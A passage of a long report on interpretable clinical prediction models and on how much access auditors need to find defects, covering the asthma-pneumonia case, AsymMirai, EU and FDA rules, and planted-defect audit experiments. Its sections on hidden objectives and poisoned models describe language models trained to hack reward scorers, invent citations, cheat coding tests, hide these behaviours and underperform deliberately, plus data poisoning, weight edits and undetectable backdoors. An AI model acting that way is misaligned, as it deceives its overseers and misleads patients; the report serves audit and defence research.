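|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.22 |
| Age and cancer together | 86, no cancer | +0.07 |
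| Total | | −1.00 |

A total of −1 is a probability of 27%. A doctor can check every line, and would probably question the one for asthma.

Reading the curves can also establish facts about every possible patient. Suppose a pneumothorax risk model adds 0.2 to the log odds if the patient has a chest drain and 0 otherwise, and no pair term involves drains. A change in log odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so recording a drain can never change the predicted probability by more than 0.05.

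Software can also draw curves for an opaque model, but those curves only approximate the model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests explanations by adding up the effects they describe and checking how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. The paper proves that one common kind of curve gives the best possible additive summary of a model when the variables are independent, but not when they depend on each other, as clinical variables usually do. In an additive model without pair terms, the curves are the whole calculation, so the total is exact.

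### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still decided not to use them on patients, because a less accurate model that learned if-then rules had produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

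The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must also have learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they were more worried about other dangerous patterns they could not see, so they chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

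Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's data sets. The model had 56 terms, and the asthma pattern was visible in one of them. A reviewer can delete that term or redraw it. For the imaginary patient above, deleting the term raises the predicted risk from 27% to 31%, and changing it from −0.22 to +0.22 raises the risk to 36%. Because patients with asthma usually received intensive care, the data can't show which correction is right, and doctors have to decide.

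The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive treatment was again the cause. The 1990s rules were readable, but Caruana said in a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that they had not included chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers had not known about those patterns.

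Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, returned to these records, from 78 hospitals in 23 states. They estimated that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain. The estimates varied little between types of model, which supports the suspicion that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern.

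### Why the accuracy test missed it

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. About 10.9% of patients in the data died. If 1,000 patients without asthma have that risk, 109 die, compared with 89 of 1,000 otherwise similar patients with asthma, whose odds of death are 20% lower. A model that predicts 89 deaths is correct, so one edited to treat asthma as a danger, with a term of +0.22, appears less accurate because it predicts 132. External validation would probably give the same result, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients intensively.

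A black-box test could still have found the flaw. Anyone able to run the model could have changed "asthma" from no to yes in a few hundred records and watched the predicted risk fall. With only 46 variables, a tester could even have tested each one this way. But the result would hold only for the records tested, because an opaque model might treat asthma differently when other variables differ. A reviewer of the additive model only needs to read the asthma curve and any pair terms that include asthma.

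The problem also appears in recent intensive care records. Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and lower for those with severely raised levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at a creatinine level of 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. This fits the idea that treatment lowers the sickest patients' risk, although observational records can't prove it.

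### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data (tables of meaningful variables). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, reports no evidence of a general trade-off but says that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

Recent clinical comparisons mostly support her. The AUCs for the first two tasks in the table come from Caruana and colleagues. The third row comes from *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, a 2025 study of mental health among Aboriginal mothers around the time of birth. The last row comes from *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, a 2026 study of emergency patients. Boosted trees and random forests are hard to read because they combine many decision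 trees.

| Task | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 (additive) | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 (additive) | 0.784 (boosted trees) |
| Mental health around birth | 0.821 (additive) | 0.795 (random forest) |
| Critical outcomes after triage | 0.813 (logistic regression) | 0.828 (boosted trees) |

In the triage study, the difference of 0.015 has a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.040, so the opaque model could be slightly worse or noticeably better than the readable one. Other results are less favourable to readable models. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), boosted trees predicted hospital falls better than a readable score, although the readable score substantially outperformed the tool already in use.

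Developers may choose an opaque model even when it performs little better than a readable one. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* reports that LASSO, a form of regression that drops less useful variables, performed comparably to boosted trees. The team chose the boosted trees partly because they handle missing values and complex relationships well, and partly because SHAP could explain individual predictions, although LASSO would have shown the actual calculation behind each one.

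Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed data set miss the main benefit of readable models, which is that people can find errors in the data and correct them. In the pneumonia model, for example, the curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When Caruana and colleagues looked into this, they found no patients with a recorded value in that range. The records apparently gave a rate of 0 to the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured. Someone who tested only the model's AUC would have had little reason to check the heart rate data.

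### A readable model for mammograms

Images are harder, because a single pixel has no medical meaning and a curve for each one would explain nothing. A developer can instead make the last steps of the calculation readable. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) did this in *AsymMirai*, a simplified version of Mirai. Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms.

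Researchers first ran a black-box test, giving Mirai examinations in which one breast appeared twice, the second time as a mirror image. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the breast had a lesion that needed attention. This showed that Mirai relies on differences between the left and right breasts.

AsymMirai keeps Mirai's first stage, a convolutional network that turns each image into a grid of activations. It then compares the left and right grids at each location, finds the window where they differ most, and does this for both standard views. The risk score is the average of the two largest differences:

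score = ½ (largest difference in view 1 + largest difference in view 2)

The software can draw the two windows on the mammogram. Unlike a heat map added afterwards, they show a step in the actual calculation.

| AUC | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cancer within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Within 3 years, African American patients | 0.63 | 0.69 |
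| Within 3 years, White patients | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The five-year gap between AsymMirai and Mirai is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 in a direct comparison on the same mammograms), although Donnelly and colleagues describe the overall performance as similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. The gap is also large for this field. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study of different patients in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a conventional risk model. AsymMirai's loss relative to Mirai was almost as large as Mirai's gain over Tyrer-Cuzick in that study.

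In return, a radiologist can see some of AsymMirai's mistakes. In one patient without cancer, the window marked a difference caused by poor positioning of the breast, so a radiologist could have discounted AsymMirai's high score. Mirai also gave her a high score, in the 84th percentile, but didn't show where it came from.

AsymMirai only partially explains Mirai. Their scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so one accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. The patterns Mirai learned are still unknown, according to *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026).

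AsymMirai's first stage is just as opaque. The window shows where the two breasts differ in the network's activations, but not what the network detected there. *Mammo-FM* (2025) replaced this stage with a new network and built versions of Mirai and AsymMirai on top of it. The new AsymMirai makes the same readable comparison, but the activations it compares come from a different network.

A pneumothorax model with this design could compare the two lungs. But the window, like a heat map, might mark the correct side whether the network had detected the drain or the disease.

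### What a readable formula can hide

A term can be easy to read and still be misleading if its variable is correlated with another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two blood measurements of kidney function, scaled so that they are equal in every patient in the data. These three formulas then give identical scores:

0.4x₁

0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂

0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂

A reviewer of the third model would conclude that a high x₂ protects patients, while a reviewer of the second would conclude the opposite. Real measurements are never perfectly correlated, but Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that equally accurate additive models can have different and even contradictory curves. They also found that models using only a few variables could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups of patients.

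Correlation also affects repairs. If a developer deletes the asthma variable and retrains the model, a related variable such as wheezing may take over part of its effect. Deleting the asthma term without retraining avoids this but leaves any existing effect of wheezing in the model.

The shape of a curve can depend on the method used to fit it. Caruana and colleagues' curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, but a smoother type of additive model has no such jumps. The researchers suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and that the second might be an artefact. Readers can see both jumps in the curve but need more data to explain them.

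Size also limits how much of a readable model people can check. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to review carefully. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the predicted risk, which helps explain those predictions but leaves most of the model unchecked.

Even a short formula with sensible curves can predict the wrong thing. The readmission model learned from a label recording whether patients returned to hospital within 30 days. A patient who went home and died there counted as not readmitted, the same as one who recovered. A reviewer who saw only the curves could mistake a low risk of readmission for good health. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to ask how the hospital defined the label.

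### Is good evidence of results enough?

Rudin argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions partly because separate explanations of opaque models can misrepresent how those models work. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and even one that nearly always agrees may use different variables. For example, an explanation might use race to account for a score that depends only on age and criminal history, because all three are correlated.

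She also argues that users need to know what a score leaves out so they can allow for it, and that complicated models make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, the court risk score, needs more than 130 inputs. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. This is an argument for models with few inputs, since a readable formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

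The opposing view in medical ethics is that medicine has long accepted treatments nobody could explain, provided their effects were well tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials disproved it. On this view, hospitals should use the model that performs best in careful tests, because a less accurate one can harm patients, but they should use it only for the task tested.

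Defenders of this position say the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the error would have been to use it to decide who could do without that care. Caruana largely agrees. In slides from a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he says the original model is correct for insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

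They differ over how to prevent the error. Strictly limiting the model to its tested uses would have worked if someone had recognised that predicting deaths and deciding admissions were different tasks. In the 1990s, the researchers planned to use the predictions to decide admissions, and they saw the danger from a readable rule. A clinical trial might also have exposed the error, but only after patients with asthma had gone without hospital care.

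The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a model's performance depends on local patients, equipment and treatment, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. Mirai's concordance, a measure similar to AUC, was 0.76 to 0.81 on test sets from the US, Sweden and Taiwan, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a concordance of 0.63 among Mexican women. Good results for a model in one place are therefore usually weaker evidence for the next hospital than a drug trial would be.

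Readable models, like opaque ones, still need evidence of results. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes an opaque model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it identified more cases than human dispatchers, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. The dispatchers may have distrusted alerts that came without reasons, or there may have been too many false alarms. No study has established which, so the trial can't show whether a readable model would have done better.

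The case for readable models is strongest for patient records, where they often lose little or no accuracy and let doctors catch errors such as the asthma rule. For images, the last step may be the only readable part, and AsymMirai is less accurate than Mirai, so it could miss some women at high risk. A hospital choosing between the two would have to weigh the lower accuracy against the mistakes that radiologists could catch by looking at the windows. Donnelly and colleagues gave examples of such mistakes but did not count them.

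## Does inside access find defects that outside tests miss?

Nobody can yet follow the full calculation of most imaging and language models, so auditors have to decide how much access to ask for, and researchers disagree about how much is enough. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which a team plants a known defect in a model and checks whether an auditor finds it.

### The dispute over access

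Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for several reasons. Auditors can't test every input, so they must guess which ones matter, and they easily miss failures that appear only in unusual conditions, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger). Auditors also can't test the parts of a product separately, so a filter on the outputs may hide a faulty model. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the fault. A failed test also gives little indication of how to repair the model.

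With inside access, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, look for information in the activations, or train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer suppressed come back. Casper and colleagues based their arguments about what each kind of access makes possible on a survey of methods. They did not run the same audit at different levels of access and compare the results.

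In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. A company could share its training data, its training procedure, the model's architecture without the weights, or the trained model. The first three can't establish how the product behaves, because the same data and architecture can produce models that behave differently, the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found. Only the trained model provides evidence about the product itself, and queries are the least intrusive way to examine it.

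Queries also expose few trade secrets, can cover situations that haven't occurred yet, and can be reused after the developer changes the architecture. Their results are guaranteed to match the software's behaviour in practice only if the company deploys the model it submitted and hasn't tuned it to the test. Cen and Alur overstate this guarantee when they argue that software can't misreport preferences during a test the way a hiring panel can. They do list model substitution and tuning to the test as future work, and they accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

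The two positions are partly compatible, since black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. They disagree about how often further access is worthwhile. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit needs more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't tailor a standard procedure to the internals of every system.

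Their proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity g(f) that is above zero when model f breaks the rule. For the chest drain, this could be

g(f) = max |f(x with drain) − f(x)| − 0.05

where the maximum is over every X-ray x in a set S. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, it passes unless someone finds a violation, and the company gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to supply the evidence. A single pair of X-rays can prove a violation, but compliance is much harder to show with queries. How much access an audit needs therefore depends on the claim and on who has to prove it.

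### Planted defects in clinical prediction models

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) come closest to a direct comparison on clinical models. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a small network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. The network predicted odds of death for this group that were about a fifth of what they should have been.

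The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, with a tool for running calculations. In some runs the tool gave it the network's weights and predictions, and in others only the predictions. The auditor found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. On a network trained with correct records, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three runs without them. It recovered other planted relationships equally well with and without the weights, in networks of up to 38,401 weights.

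Preventing GPT-6 Astra from running code had a much larger effect. When it could only read the weights, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457.

Three runs per condition are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from access to the weights. The biased network also had only 11 inputs, each with a name and a known range. An auditor can vary 11 inputs systematically but can't do the same with the 50,176 pixels of a small X-ray.

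Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested the opposite combination, weights without calculations. Their networks applied four written rules to decide whether a radiotherapy request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Some networks had a shortcut that let them ignore one rule and still be right during training, because every training request that broke that rule also broke another. Other networks had a dose threshold that was wrong by 3 gray (a unit of radiation dose), or a trigger that let certain faulty requests through when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 audited the networks either by reading their weights or by submitting up to 150 requests.

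| Planted defect | Reading the weights | Up to 150 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden by a shortcut | Found in 12 of 12 networks | Found in 4 of 4 |
| Shifted threshold | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 1 of 1 |
| Hidden trigger | Found in 1 of 3 | Found in 1 of 3 |
| None | 2 of 5 cleared without forcing a verdict | 1 of 1 cleared |

The queries took two to three minutes per network, and reading the weights usually took longer. Each approach found the trigger in a different one of the three networks, so using both would have found two. The success with queries was only partial, because the range of volumes Claude reported was 4.5 times too wide.

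The trigger was hard to find by querying because only about 1 in 400 requests, drawn evenly across the input ranges, would fall in its window. A random set of 150 has a 69% chance of containing none. Reading the weights did no better, even though they contain the trigger regardless of which requests are tested.

A much simpler outside test beat both. Nusrat and Nusrat ran every network on 399,528 requests and compared its decisions with the written rules. This took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks. Although the requests left out the trigger's window, the networks with triggers made 354 to 473 errors, compared with at most three for the healthy ones. Planting the trigger had evidently caused errors outside that window too. But this test requires the correct answer for every possible input, and nobody can write a rule that gives the correct answer for every chest X-ray.

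Liu and Yang (2026) ran a larger experiment with real patient data in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on records from a stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. One kind of flaw lowered the log odds by 1 for a subgroup, which turns a 30% risk into 14%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third added an abrupt step at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

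It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 60% failed. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program couldn't find. As with the radiotherapy networks, recognising a sound model was harder than finding a broken one. On the models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem.

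A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to expect. The prompt for GPT-6 Astra also specified which kinds of problem to list. These results are good evidence that queries can find large, anticipated defects in models with a few dozen named inputs. They are weaker evidence that queries can find subtle defects or kinds that nobody has anticipated.

### Hidden objectives in language models

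The best-known blind audit took place outside medicine. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, did not (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Because there were only four teams, and no team had only the weights or only the data, the result can't show which of the two made the difference.

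Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of a general language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong, and was trained not to disclose it. A second language model, the auditor, had ten guesses per run to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool that gave the tested model many varied pieces of text to continue.

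Tools that used the model's internals did worse than this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. One method of altering the activations to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have.

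Some of this reflects the auditor's skill. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor failed to guess the behaviour from them, and a better auditor might have succeeded. Other studies also favour inside access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In another experiment, an auditor that compared a model's activations before and after extra training could tell what the training was about much more accurately than one that only asked questions. That method requires a copy of the model from before the extra training, which few hospitals would have.

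### Poisoned medical models

Someone can also plant a defect by adding false or manipulated examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as unaltered models on the standard medical benchmarks. A check that compared the models' statements with a database of established biomedical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

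That check used only the models' outputs. The benchmarks missed the poisoning because they didn't cover the false statements, so this is as much an argument for better-targeted outside tests as for inside access.

Benchmarks for general language models have the same weakness. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 models with their poisoned versions on three common benchmarks, and the scores differed by only 1.0 percentage point on average. The poisoned version scored slightly higher in 16 of the 36 comparisons.

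An attacker can also change the finished model without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. The team confirmed the insertion with 1,025 false facts. An auditor who inspected the original training data would find nothing wrong. Comparing the weights with the developer's original file would reveal that someone had changed them, but not what the change did.

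Ordinary accuracy tests are worst at finding defects that appear only when the input contains a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a clinical language model that predicts correctly from patients' notes unless they contain a chosen trigger. A hospital that tests such a model on its own past notes will see normal accuracy.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

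Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. They consider a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

If an auditor can only submit queries, the company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security already depends on.

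The result for auditors who have the weights is narrower. It covers two simple kinds of model, one that uses a technique called random Fourier features and one with a single layer of randomly chosen ReLU units. For these, an efficient test D that receives the complete model can hardly do better than guessing:

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

where ε becomes negligibly small as the company makes the key more secure. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For the first kind of model, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, the problem is to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. Most experts believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

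Having the training data doesn't help in these cases either, because the company uses the genuine data unaltered. The client would have to verify the training run itself, including any random numbers used in it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this verification would take the company much more work than honest training, and that it is better suited to clients buying computing power than to clients buying expertise.

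The theorem means that an audit which finds nothing can't rule out deliberate tampering by whoever trained the model. It doesn't show that any medical product contains a backdoor, and the result about weights doesn't extend to the deep networks that read X-rays. The theorem also doesn't conflict with formal verification, because no known exact method is efficient in this sense.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a more encouraging result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker teaches the model by example which inputs are triggers, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule in the same way. Those examples are hard to get. A hospital that had already collected many triggered failures might work out the rule behind them, but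 the result doesn't help a hospital discover that a backdoor exists.

### When training records matter more

These comparisons don't show that inside access generally finds more defects. For small clinical models with named inputs, testers found large planted defects about as well by querying the model as by inspecting its weights. Neither approach reliably found a rare trigger, and both had trouble confirming that a model was sound. There is less evidence for imaging models. In the heat-map experiments, a black-box test established which models used the planted hospital tag. In the CheXpert experiment, internal features pointed to the chest drain. For imaging models, inside access may be most useful for suggesting what to test from outside.

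An auditor can't answer some questions from the model alone. In Liu and Yang's simulated records, querying the network and inspecting its weights both showed that it assigned older women farmers an unusually low risk. Neither method could show whether these women really died less often or whether the hospital had failed to record their deaths. An auditor would have to find out how the hospital collected its records.

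In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Of the listed relationships that passed a check against the original training data, 33% held. The models contained most of the relationships GPT-6 Astra described, but many of these were noise the models had learned.

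Training records are also the quickest way to find a shortcut that is present in both the training and test data. In the radiotherapy experiment, a table of which rules each training request broke would have shown that one rule was never broken alone. Counting the chest drains in a pneumothorax training set can likewise reveal a possible shortcut, but it can't show whether the finished model uses it.

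Deliberately poisoned data are harder to spot than unbalanced data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried two automatic filters for unusual training examples. With false alarms limited to 5%, one caught only 2.8% of the poisoned examples in a set of exam questions. The other ranked examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted them. Its AUC on the same set was 0.029, so it nearly always rated the poisoned examples as less suspicious than the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would have separated them almost perfectly, but an auditor who didn't already know which examples were poisoned would have had no reason to reverse it. With a record of where each example came from and who labelled it, the auditor could check examples without relying on how unusual they look.

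## What access do regulators, hospitals and outside auditors get?

The company that makes a clinical model normally holds its weights and training records, so what anyone else can test depends on what a law or contract obliges the company to share. From 2028, EU law will entitle the organisations that assess medical AI products to see the training data and, as a last resort, the weights. In the United States, the FDA works mainly from documents and test results that companies submit. Hospitals can usually run a product but not look inside it, and independent researchers get whatever a company agrees to give them.

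### Data first, weights last in the EU

Before a company can sell a pneumothorax detector in the EU, it normally has to be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to check whether products meet the law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices need this check under the EU's device law, and needing it automatically makes them high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The main exceptions are some low-risk devices that makers can certify themselves.

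Annex VII of the AI Act lists what a notified body can examine. The table summarises the annex's wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes.

| Point | What the notified body can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Read the technical documentation and get full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate | Data access must be relevant and limited to what the task requires |
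| 4.4 | Demand more evidence or tests from the company, or run tests itself | It runs its own tests if the company's don't satisfy it |
| 4.5 | Get access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters | Access must be necessary, all other reasonable means must have proved insufficient, and the body must give reasons |
| 5.2 and 5.3 | Visit the sites where the company develops and tests the system, audit it periodically and run further tests | These powers serve to supervise the company's quality management |

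Article 43(3) applies all of these points to medical devices. The company still follows the device law's procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. One paragraph of point 4.6 also applies, which requires the company to retrain the model before applying for a new assessment if the training data fail the Act's requirements.

For the pneumothorax detector, a notified body could start by counting how many of the training X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a chest drain. If most do, it could demand separate sensitivity figures for patients with and without drains, or measure them itself. A large gap would be a strong reason to refuse approval, whatever the weights contain. The body might still ask for the weights if the company blamed the gap on something else, such as smaller pneumothoraces in untreated patients, and tests with edited X-rays didn't show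 which explanation was right.

This order works for the chest drain problem but less well for rare hidden triggers, because a notified body that sees only good results will struggle to argue that its tests were insufficient. It could argue that the Act also requires robustness and cybersecurity, which testing on a sample of X-rays cannot establish. Nobody knows yet how strictly companies and notified bodies will interpret these conditions, because the duties have not taken effect.

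### When the EU duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, applies the Act's high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Products on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some products for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

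Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can also check AI systems under the Act if they meet certain requirements on competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the device law already protects patients at least as well as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's duties can be removed. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It does not cover Article 43 or Annex VII, so notified bodies would keep their rights of access but might have fewer requirements to check.

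A reform of the device law, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, could change much more. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026.

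In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV association, which represents German testing companies, warns that the MDR/IVDR reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of its members are notified bodies, so they have a commercial interest in more testing, but the concern about access is real. Article 43(3) of the Act currently covers medical devices because they are listed in Section A of Annex I. Most of the Act, including Article 43 and Annex VII, does not apply directly to products in Section B. Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B during the 2026 negotiations, but the final compromise left them in Section A. If the reform moved them, notified bodies would have only the access that the device law provides.

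### What the FDA asks companies to submit

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a company should include when it applies to sell an AI device. It is a draft, issued for comment in January and marked "Not for Implementation". Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could use another approach that satisfies the law.

The draft calls for a description of the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters. The description should also cover how the company trained the model, including the loss function, the training settings and curves showing how the loss fell, and how it chose any alert threshold. A company that started from an existing model should say where that model came from and which data went into it. The description should be detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an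 equivalent model".

A model equivalent to the one on sale can behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues' kidney models did, so a reviewer who knows exactly how a model was built still needs test results for the version that will be used on patients. The FDA asks companies to report any differences between the tested and released versions, partly to check that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

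The FDA wants performance results for the whole intended population and for subgroups. It also warns about shortcuts, which may be hard to spot in a complex model. But dividing patients by age, sex, race or type of disease would not separate those with chest drains from those without. The company would have to think of comparing those two groups, or a reviewer would have to ask for the comparison.

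The right test also depends on how doctors will use the product. The FDA may focus on whether a detector that works alone gives correct answers. A study of a detector that assists radiologists might instead compare their performance with and without it.

Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an older device. According to the draft, the older device does not have to use AI, as long as both have the same intended use and the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

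The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images, such as a pneumothorax detector. One condition of the exemption is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A short, readable score easily meets this condition. A language model's written explanation is a much weaker basis for review because it may leave out what determined the answer.

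### An exam for generative AI

Generative models, which write free text or create images, are harder to assess because their answers can vary and there may be no single correct one. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use these models. The paper lists 26 questions about how the FDA might proceed. It is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

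The FDA's discussion paper would rate each function of a device on two scales, the harm a wrong output could do and how independently the function acts. The second scale runs from information that doesn't direct anyone to act up to fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of the low end and prescribing medication as one of the high end. Devices for patients may need stricter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less likely to notice a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

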